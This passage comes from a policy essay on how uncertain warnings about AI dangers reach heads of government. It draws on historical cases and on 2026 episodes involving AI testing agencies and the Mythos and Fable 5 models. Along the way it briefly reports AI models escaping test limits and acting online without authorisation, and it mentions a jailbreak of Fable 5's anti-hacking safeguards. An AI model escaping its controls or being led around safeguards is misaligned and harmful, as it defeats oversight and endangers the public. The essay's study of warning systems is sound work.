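A wide range of estimates is often enough to decide whether to tell the leader. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that a model could escape at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, and both think that 1 in 100 escapes would lead to catastrophe. Their values of p are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If telling the leader costs US$1 million, even the lower estimate just meets the threshold. If it costs US$1 billion, neither does. The researchers agree on the decision in both cases, so they would do better to spend their time on how the leader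 is likely to react.

Yes-or-no questions work better when a company would be guessing even if it gave a range of probabilities. A company can honestly say that a result surprised its testers without knowing how probable a catastrophe is. It should still attach the raw count, which an agency can check against the logs.

### How to keep out wild claims

The opposite worry is that the formula requires too many briefings, because almost any p meets the threshold if L is large enough. Suppose an official values each of the world's 8 billion lives at US$10 million, so that human extinction would cost US$80 quadrillion. If r is 1 percent and a briefing costs US$1 million, the threshold falls to about 1 in 800 million. It is hard to be that confident that a particular crank is wrong. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger extracts money by promising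 an enormous reward that he almost certainly cannot deliver.

Ord and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove it harmless. They answered that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two remote possibilities cancel out. The same reasoning applies to many wild claims about AI. If a stranger predicts a disaster but offers no mechanism, shutting down a model is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, so r is zero. A test log in which a model got past its controls is different, because it points to a particular danger and particular ways of reducing it.

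Price relies more on the people who raise the concern. He says a practical response has to draw on their expertise, and the probabilities that leading scientists give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. This supports his case for taking the subject seriously, but it is less useful for judging a single finding, because a scientist may believe that AI in general has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and still think that a particular test result means nothing.

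Expertise also cannot replace evidence that others can examine. Teller was an expert and his question deserved an answer, but Bethe's calculation showed how seriously to take it. A sensible rule for AI would require a warning to describe a mechanism, include a result that another team could try to reproduce, and name something the government could do. The stranger's claim meets none of these requirements, while a warning about the 10 escapes in 10,000 trials could meet all three.

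A minimum probability would exclude some of the remaining cases. The choice between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 is partly arbitrary, and any minimum will occasionally exclude a real danger. But the burden on a leader grows with the number of warnings. If every warning had a probability of exactly 1 in 100,000, a leader would hear, on average, 99,999 false alarms for each real catastrophe and would stop listening long before it came. A minimum that low makes sense only if somebody else reads most of the warnings first.

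## Whether agencies and advisers pass uncertain warnings on

In the United States, that reader might be a scientist at the Commerce Department's testing centre or an analyst at the NSA. In Britain it would probably be someone at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. People disagree about how much these officials should hold back from the leader they serve.

Supporters of screening want experts to examine each finding and send the head of government only the few that survive. A president cannot tell whether a mock network was realistic, but a good laboratory can repeat the test. Screening also guards against a company that exaggerates a danger to delay its rivals.

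Others want a direct route to the leader for the gravest concerns, because they think officials discard warnings that are uncertain or unwelcome. Officials face quick embarrassment if they pass on a false alarm, but they may have retired before anyone discovers that they held back a warning that was correct.

Even conscientious officials remove doubt when they summarise. James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), called this "uncertainty absorption", in which people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions.

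### What a second check gains and loses

Suppose companies produce 1,000 worrying findings, and one of them points to a real catastrophe. Their staff catch 90 percent of real dangers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. On average, they will flag 0.9 real dangers and about 50 harmless findings, so fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 51 warnings will be real.

An agency then checks those 51 warnings with the same accuracy, and its mistakes are independent of the companies' mistakes. It passes on 90 percent of the 0.9 real warnings, which is 0.81, and 5 percent of the 50 false ones, which is 2.5. The leader now gets about 3.3 warnings, and about 24 percent of them are real. But the chance of missing the real danger has risen from 10 to 19 percent. A third check, by an equally accurate adviser, would raise both percentages again.

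| Who checks | Warnings that reach the leader | Share that are real | Chance of missing the real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 51 | 1.8 percent | 10 percent |
| Companies, then an agency | 3.3 | 24 percent | 19 percent |
| Companies, an agency, then an adviser | 0.85 | 85 percent | 27 percent |

Whether the agency's check is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm costs. In the earlier example of a US$10 trillion catastrophe, telling the leader averted US$100 billion of the loss, so raising the chance of a miss by 9 percentage points loses US$9 billion on average. The check also spares the leader about 47 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if each would have cost more than about US$190 million. A briefing costs far less than that, but the expected cost of an overreaction in that example, US$1 billion, is well above it. The case for screening therefore depends more on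 the risk that the leader will overreact or stop listening than on the time briefings take.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 10 of the 1,000 findings were real instead of one, about 15 percent of the companies' own warnings would be real, and a leader might manage without the agency. An agency can also do better than the table shows if it sends doubtful findings back for another test instead of discarding them.

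### When the agency makes the same mistakes as the company

An agency's errors are unlikely to be fully independent of the company's. The agency may read the company's logs, use its mock network and hire people who trained at the same few firms. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the leader would still get 51 warnings. If it copied the company's judgement on half the findings and judged the other half independently, the leader would get about 27 warnings, of which only 3 percent would be real, and the chance of a miss would be 14.5 percent.

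It also matters which mistakes the company and the agency have in common.

| Mistakes in common | Warnings that reach the leader | Share that are real | Chance of missing the real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 24 percent | 19 percent |
| All | 51 | 1.8 percent | 10 percent |
| Only missed dangers | 3.4 | 26 percent | 10 percent |
| Only false alarms | 51 | 1.6 percent | 19 percent |

The bottom row applies if the agency is misled by the same test as the company and drops real dangers for its own reasons, such as political pressure. The leader would then be as overloaded as before and more likely to miss the real danger.

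If the company dismisses a real danger, the agency never sees the finding and can't correct the mistake. One remedy is to give the agency all 1,000 findings and tell the leader about any that either the company or the agency flags. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a real danger falls to 1 percent. But the leader then gets 98 warnings, 97 of them false.

As a compromise, the companies could send five of their 51 warnings straight to the leader while the agency checks the rest. If a real danger they have flagged is among those five half the time, the leader gets about eight warnings in total, of which 11 percent are real, and the chance that a real danger doesn't reach the leader is 14.5 percent. The direct route thus recovers half of the real warnings that the agency's check would lose.

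### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Albert Einstein wrote in a letter to President Roosevelt, signed on 2 August 1939, that physicists would probably soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium. He added that it was conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He also suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to stay in permanent contact with the physicists, which would give them a direct route to the president.

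The physicists gave the letter to Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who advised Roosevelt unofficially. He did not discuss it with the president until 11 October, ten weeks after Einstein signed it. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Energy Department, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. But on 3 October Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped draft the letter, told Einstein that Sachs still had it. Sachs had gathered from Roosevelt's secretary that the president was overburdened, so he had decided to wait. Szilard thought Sachs might prove useless and gave him ten more days.

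Roosevelt was noncommittal when he first heard the argument, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt then moved quickly, and a government committee on uranium met on 21 October. Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it. That agency is now NIST, which includes the centre that tests AI models.

The committee was slow. Its work led to a first outlay of US$6,000 in February 1940. In the summer of 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb could be built in about two years. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain in August to ask why the Americans had not responded, he learned that Briggs had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the committee.

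The British conclusions reached Roosevelt anyway, because a draft had also gone to Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research and reported directly to the president. According to Gosling, Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, without waiting for an American review to finish. Even with direct access, Bush did not always get a quick answer. Roosevelt replied to a March 1942 report in two days, but took more than seven weeks to reply to the one before it. The United States entered the war during those weeks.

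The episode supports warning heads of government directly, because a well-meaning friend delayed the warning and a cautious official held back the evidence that followed it. But the letter was only partly right. Einstein suspected that Germany was working towards a bomb, and Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning. An agency with good intelligence about Germany might have correctly rejected the most urgent part of the warning.

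### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By 1945 some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted to warn the government about using it. A committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, finished a report on 11 June. The committee argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control of the weapons harder to achieve, and it recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

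Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, sent the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, the next day with a covering memo. In it, Compton objected that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save, or the warning its use would give the world about future wars. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, thinks that objection was mistaken and that Compton meant to blunt the report's effect. Compton also assured Stimson that a panel of four scientists would consider the matter in a few days. The panel reported on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

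Compton was also a member of that panel, so he had a hand in both the covering note and the second opinion. The panel's agreement with the note was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, though Stimson might have thought the two came from different sources.

Szilard tried to bypass these officials. In March 1945 he wrote a memo for Roosevelt, and Einstein wrote to ask the president to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk, according to Byers. Szilard then asked to see President Truman but instead met James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state. Byrnes was unsympathetic and thought the Soviet Union would be more manageable if the United States had the bomb.

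On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard completed a petition to Truman signed by 70 people at the laboratory. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it moved slowly:

- Compton forwarded it on 24 July.
- It reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to use the weapon.
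- Groves held it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office.
- Stimson's staff decided not to send it to the White House, because the responsible officials had already settled the question and Truman was abroad.

The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. No known record shows that Truman saw either document.

These papers show officials stopping an unwelcome message rather than an uncertain one. Groves wanted the bomb used and controlled the timing of a petition against its use. The scientists were giving political and moral advice, and a test result would be harder to dismiss as outside their role. Even if Truman had read the petition, he might not have changed anything. The physicist Niels Bohr had already put similar concerns to Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in person in 1944, and they rejected his proposal.

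### Frank Press's memo to Carter

On 7 July 1977 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, sent him a memo about fossil fuels and "the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change". Press wrote that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5 to 5 degrees Celsius. He feared the danger could grow out of control because countries could not switch quickly to other fuels once the effects became obvious. He wanted Carter to take the risk into account in long-term energy planning, but did not ask for emergency action.

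James Schlesinger, Carter's energy adviser and soon to be the first secretary of energy, thought the policy implications were "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives".

Press worked for President Carter and wrote to him directly, so he already had the access that critics of screening want. An adviser could still weaken the warning without blocking it, by telling Carter that it was not yet his concern.

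Schlesinger's advice also treated two decisions as one, though they call for different levels of certainty. The estimated range of 0.5 to 5 degrees was wide enough that he could reasonably advise against expensive new policies. But presidential involvement might have meant only an hour's briefing and a request for more research, and those needed much less certainty. At Press's request, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question in 1979, and its panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3 degrees, give or take 1.5. By 2025 the carbon dioxide concentration was about 1.5 times its pre-industrial level, the lower end of what Press had forecast for 2037.

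It is hard to say how much harm the advice did, because Carter left office in January 1981 and might have achieved little by then even if he had been more interested.

### Why three cases cannot settle the question

A search for suppressed warnings will find the ones that later seemed important. Historians study the memo predicting climate change, but not the many letters to the White House that officials rightly ignored. In the arithmetic above, the agency correctly stops more than 500 false alarms for every real danger it fails to report, but histories would record only the real danger.

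Another warning from the wartime bomb project, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, also seems not to have reached the president. In this case, though, the officials who did not pass it on were right that this would not happen.

The three cases show that a warning can stall when a messenger waits for a better moment, an official with a stake in the outcome controls the timing, or an adviser calls the matter premature. They can't show how often this happens. To find that out, a researcher would need every warning an agency received over several years, including the ones it rejected, and would have to judge each by what people knew at the time. Such a study is impossible at agencies that keep no record of the warnings they reject.

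### The American centre and the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November. The story relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

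The centre was already weak. It gets US$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. But the order in the Federal Register gives the Commerce Department, acting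 through NIST, only a consulting role in setting up the new reviews.

An objection has also come from Trump's own party. In a letter of 30 June, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He pointed out that it had exposed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than four months later, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing.

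Some people quoted in the same story see an advantage in the new arrangement because staff closer to the president may gain influence and perhaps money. An urgent finding would also pass through fewer people to reach the president. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute results that the AI industry dislikes.

The critics can point to other agencies. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside its administrator's office. An official has since said that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). When the White House picked Pulte as acting intelligence chief, Senator Mark Warner said it wanted someone to "provide the narrative it wants, not the intelligence we need", according to Lawfare. These examples don't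 show that anyone has changed one of CAISSI's findings, and nobody has reported that.

### The British institute's line to ministers

Britain has openly moved its AI Security Institute closer to the prime minister. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it was abolishing the science department and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also describes a new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

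The AI Security Institute therefore has two likely routes to the prime minister, one through the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet, and the other through the prime minister's adviser. In June, before the move, the institute listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so staff could report a finding to a colleague who spoke to the prime minister.

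That is convenient, but one person may then help to produce a finding and also advise on how seriously to take it. Compton was in a similar position in 1945, though he seems to have wanted to play a warning down. A scientist who advises a prime minister could as easily overstate the importance of her own institute's results.

The ministerial route is complicated. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop objects that the minister now divides his time between two departments, and that spreading the old department's work over three will make coordination harder. Parliament can still question him. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) records that a Commons committee wrote to him on 4 September to ask for an update after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits.

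To its credit, the institute has moved quickly to report a problem in its own tests. When models did things online that it had not authorised, it stopped the tests and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the legal news service Out-Law. But an incident like this is easier to recognise than a finding, and the government's announcement of the July changes includes no rule for when a finding must go to the prime minister.

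Unlike CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute has published broad assessments of what advanced models can do. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung stressed the importance of independent evaluation. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it can repeat some of a company's tests and is less likely to copy the company's mistakes.

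The British institute is vulnerable because it relies on companies for early access to their models, and most of the leading companies are American. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that it is unknown whether Trump's unpublished testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute might have no finding to pass on.

### Independence and access

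Access to a head of government mainly saves time. Bush could see Roosevelt within weeks of reading the British report, while Szilard spent months trying to reach two presidents. Independence matters mainly because an agency that fears its leader's displeasure will withhold warnings of some real dangers for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It can do this while still passing on many false alarms.

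An agency can inform a leader early and still have safeguards against burying a warning if it works close to the leader, may publish, and someone outside the executive can inspect what it rejected. Britain is closer to this than the United States. CAISSI's reported arrangement informs the White House early but has few of these safeguards. An informal conversation may leave no record, and the centre cannot publish its results. If a White House official told the staff to drop a grave finding, Congress would probably not learn of it.

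Outsiders have had little success getting information by other means. The administration declined to give key documents about its testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A written rule would help more than another reorganisation. It could give an agency 48 hours to tell the leader's office about any finding above a stated severity, and require it to record its reasons whenever it withheld one. A few legislators with security clearances could read that record each year. The record would deter officials from withholding findings because they are unwelcome, and over time it would show how often officials had been wrong to withhold a finding.

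The rule could also include a narrow direct route for warnings. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to use the Dissent Channel to send a disagreement past their superiors to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who must reply. Twenty-three members of the US embassy staff in Kabul used it in July 2021 to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and it fell on 15 August. The secretary of state's spokesman said that the secretary read every such message.

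## What heads of government do with uncertain warnings

The secretary of state had the Kabul warning roughly a month before the city fell, and the evacuation was still chaotic. A warning is worth sending only if the leader will do better with it than without it, which r measures in the threshold formula. The leader may also do worse, by responding in a way that does more harm than the danger justified.

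Nobody has measured how often heads of government respond well to uncertain warnings. The evidence consists of a few well-documented cases, interviews with officials, and experiments on people who mostly have much less power than a head of government.

### Gerald Ford and the swine flu of 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found that he and several others had caught a virus related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Doctors confirmed 13 cases at the base, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected. Searches elsewhere found no sign of the virus spreading between people.

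The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by a later health secretary, reports that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent but did not tell one another these figures. Three days later David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo calling a pandemic a "strong possibility".

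Officials can remove doubt from a warning by exaggerating the danger as well as by playing it down. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, and an official answered "unknown". Mathews then told the budget director in a note that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Within five days a private guess of perhaps 1 in 10 had become a certainty, though nobody had learned anything new about the virus. Mathews had also treated whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu as a single question.

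President Ford reviewed the proposal on 22 March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was possible but would not give a probability, although he once offered "one to 99". Ford's aides warned him that he would gain nothing politically. Nobody warned him about serious side effects, trouble with liability insurance or disagreement among the experts. One participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford rejected the plan.

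Ford handled the next step fairly well. He delayed his decision for two days to hear from scientists outside the government, asked them for objections, and offered to see any doubters alone in the Oval Office, but nobody came. Many attendees believed that he had already decided and that the meeting was for show, and one later regretted keeping quiet. Russell Alexander, an adviser who had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, was not invited. On the afternoon of the meeting, Ford asked Congress for US$135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

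By July there had been no more cases, and most specialists sensed that the odds were falling. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper said a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an unknown probability cannot fall, so Ford had no grounds to reconsider.

Vaccination began on 1 October and ended on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then, doctors had noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated. Their risk of developing the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, about 11 times the risk for unvaccinated people, and their risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. Those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths, while the pandemic itself did not occur.

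### Why a false alarm can be a reasonable decision

A leader who acts on dangers with a 10 percent probability will be responding to a false alarm nine times out of ten, so the outcome alone does not show that Ford was wrong. A better test is whether his decision made sense given the probability at the time.

Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, about as many as the CDC now attributes to the 1968 pandemic, and that vaccinating all 213 million people beforehand would have saved half of them. At 1 death per 2 million people vaccinated, the vaccine would have killed about 107. The government could instead have stored the vaccine until a second outbreak. Suppose that delay would have reduced the number saved from 50,000 to 40,000. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, minus deaths from the vaccine.

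| Chance of a pandemic | Vaccinate everyone at once | Store the vaccine and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4,890 | 3,990 |
| 2 percent | 890 | 800 |
| 1 percent | 390 | 400 |
| 0.2 percent | −7 | 80 |

Mass vaccination and storing the vaccine are equally good policies when the chance is just over 1 percent. The advisers' private estimates in March were higher than that, so on these figures mass vaccination was defensible. By October, after more than seven months without another outbreak, storing the vaccine may well have been better. Ford needed a probability estimate to compare the two, but Cooper refused to give him one.

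The calculation leaves out money and non-fatal paralysis, and in March nobody knew the vaccine's death rate. The harm from waiting is also a guess. Sencer's staff thought air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond, while sceptical state officials later claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme they had helped to run. They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserved serious debate, and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. They also wrote that the CDC had deliberately underemphasised the 1918 pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which mentioned the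 pandemic in the second item on its list of facts.

The false alarm damaged the CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists widely trusted. The formula should include this damage too, because people may be slower to believe the next warning.

In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release a vaccine that protected against swine flu and another strain. He wrote to President Carter to explain the problem but made the decision himself, so Carter was informed without having to stake his own reputation on it. Califano heard his advisers in an open meeting with television cameras present, and approved the vaccine only for people at high risk.

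### The Mythos warnings of April 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company briefed senior US officials on these abilities before releasing the model to a small group of companies in April 2026, according to a source in a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's founders later confirmed that the company had briefed the administration.

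About a week before Anthropic released Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed deregulation, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that he grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

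On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

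This was a proportionate response. The meeting took little effort to arrange because many of the bankers were already in town, and stronger defences would be useful even if Mythos proved less dangerous than Anthropic feared.

Not everyone in the government trusted the warning. One official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still went to the White House on 17 April. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to ask him about Mythos. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive",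 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

### The confrontation in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe what happened next, partly from sources familiar with Amazon. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so by phone that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

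On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding the company to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

Anthropic and the US government disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through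 a fair and transparent legal process.

Trump's adviser David Sacks, giving the administration's account, said that a trusted partner had reported the problem and that Amodei had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a way around the safeguards on a cyberweapon was almost bound to be serious.

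Jassy's call may not have been the only cause. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Users began to regain access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

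Much of the dispute was about whether the method let Fable do anything dangerous that other public models could not. Officials could have tested this by trying the same tasks on several models, but probably not in 90 minutes. If Anthropic was right, the government cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people for more than two weeks and gained very little safety. The end of the restrictions does not prove that Anthropic was right, because the danger may have been real but fixable.

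None of these accounts describes a company warning Trump himself. Vance and Bessent could reach him quickly, but they were intermediaries. Bessent was responsible for the financial system, so he may have understood a warning about hacking mainly as a warning about banks.

A second company, Amazon, also gave the June warning. It had invested at least US$13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, which made its concern more credible. A duty covering only a developer's findings about its own models would not have required Amazon to report anything.

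### What research says about how leaders receive warnings

In "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts examined surprise attacks and other intelligence failures. He concluded that leaders usually made the worst mistakes, and the people who collected the information seldom did. Leaders misjudged what they received because they were busy and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit their existing policies. Betts doubted that reforms could eliminate such failures. More sensitive warning systems produce more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive. Israel, for example, partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and was badly unprepared when Egypt attacked in October.

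Betts studied only failures, whereas Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto examined why officials accept some warnings of armed conflict and dismiss others. Their book, *Warning about War* (2019), draws on interviews and case studies, including the Rwandan genocide. It questions the common view that leaders simply lack the will to act, and treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. A warning's success depends partly on whether the recipient trusts the source and can see something useful to do.

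The Mythos case fits this account. When Anthropic described its own model's dangers, some officials took it as a sales pitch. But the government acted within about a day when Amazon reported a much narrower problem.

The wording of a warning also matters. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The general who had led the assessment later said he had meant about 30 percent. Kennedy approved the invasion, and it failed within three days.

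In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked what probability phrases such as "very unlikely" conveyed. The panel uses "very unlikely" for a chance below 10 percent, but readers typically chose much higher numbers. They also understood "very likely" as less probable than the panel intended. Many misread the phrases even when they could consult the panel's definitions. A larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, found the same pattern, though readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. A leader told that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" might therefore imagine a 30 percent chance when the company means 1 in 1,000.

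Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) ran experiments in which national security professionals assessed proposed actions such as military operations. Participants who were given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky action, and more willing to gather further information, than those who were given them in words. This is some evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

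Two other studies suggest why leaders may respond badly even to a clear warning. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) showed policymakers and others results from evaluations of aid programmes. Good news changed participants' minds more than bad news did, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) found that politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep an existing policy and to persist with one that had already cost a lot. Ford's decision in July 1976 fits that tendency, although Cooper's answer gave him little reason to change course.

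None of these experiments tested a president or prime minister who had advisers in the room and an election to win.

### What a usable warning contains

The cases and experiments suggest six things that a warning should include:

1. The claim should describe one specific danger. Mathews combined the spread of a virus with its severity and arrived at a million deaths.
2. The probability should be a numerical range, because "unknown" told Ford nothing and cannot be updated.
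3. The basis for the estimate should include the raw results and any disagreement among the experts. Ford never heard that his advisers' estimates differed by a factor of ten.
4. The warning should state what evidence would change the estimate. This was Alexander's unanswered question, and Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking it whenever experts will not give numbers.
5. The time available should be stated separately for each decision. Manufacturers had to order eggs for the vaccine within two weeks, but Sencer applied the same deadline to the decision to vaccinate everyone.
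6. The options should include at least one that is cheap and reversible.

On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received an intelligence briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It included a claim and some of the evidence for it, but no probability, date or options for responding. Bush later told the 9/11 Commission that he had understood it as historical.

A company with an invented finding about water-treatment plants could cover all six points in six sentences:

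> In a closed test, our unreleased model shut down a copy of the control software that runs about a third of the country's water-treatment plants. We think its method has a 5 to 20 percent chance of working on a real plant. If it would work, we think there is a 10 to 30 percent chance that an attacker will discover it within six months. We based these estimates on 4 successes in 200 trials and the judgement of five engineers, one of whom thinks the method has less than a 1 percent chance of working on a real plant. A supervised test at one plant would take a week, and if the method failed there, we would lower our estimate that it works on real plants to below 1 percent. The model is offline and you do not need to decide anything today, but other developers may have equally capable models in about three months. You could wait for more laboratory results, order the test at one plant, or warn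 every plant now, which would cost about US$30 million and might alert attackers.

The official who presents the note should multiply the two probabilities for the leader, which gives a 0.5 to 6 percent chance that an attacker will have a working method within six months. The company does not recommend an option, which leaves room for independent advice.

The format cannot correct a bad estimate, but another laboratory could check the 200 trials, and the leader could ask to speak to the dissenting engineer.

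### Whether leaders' mistakes make warnings pointless

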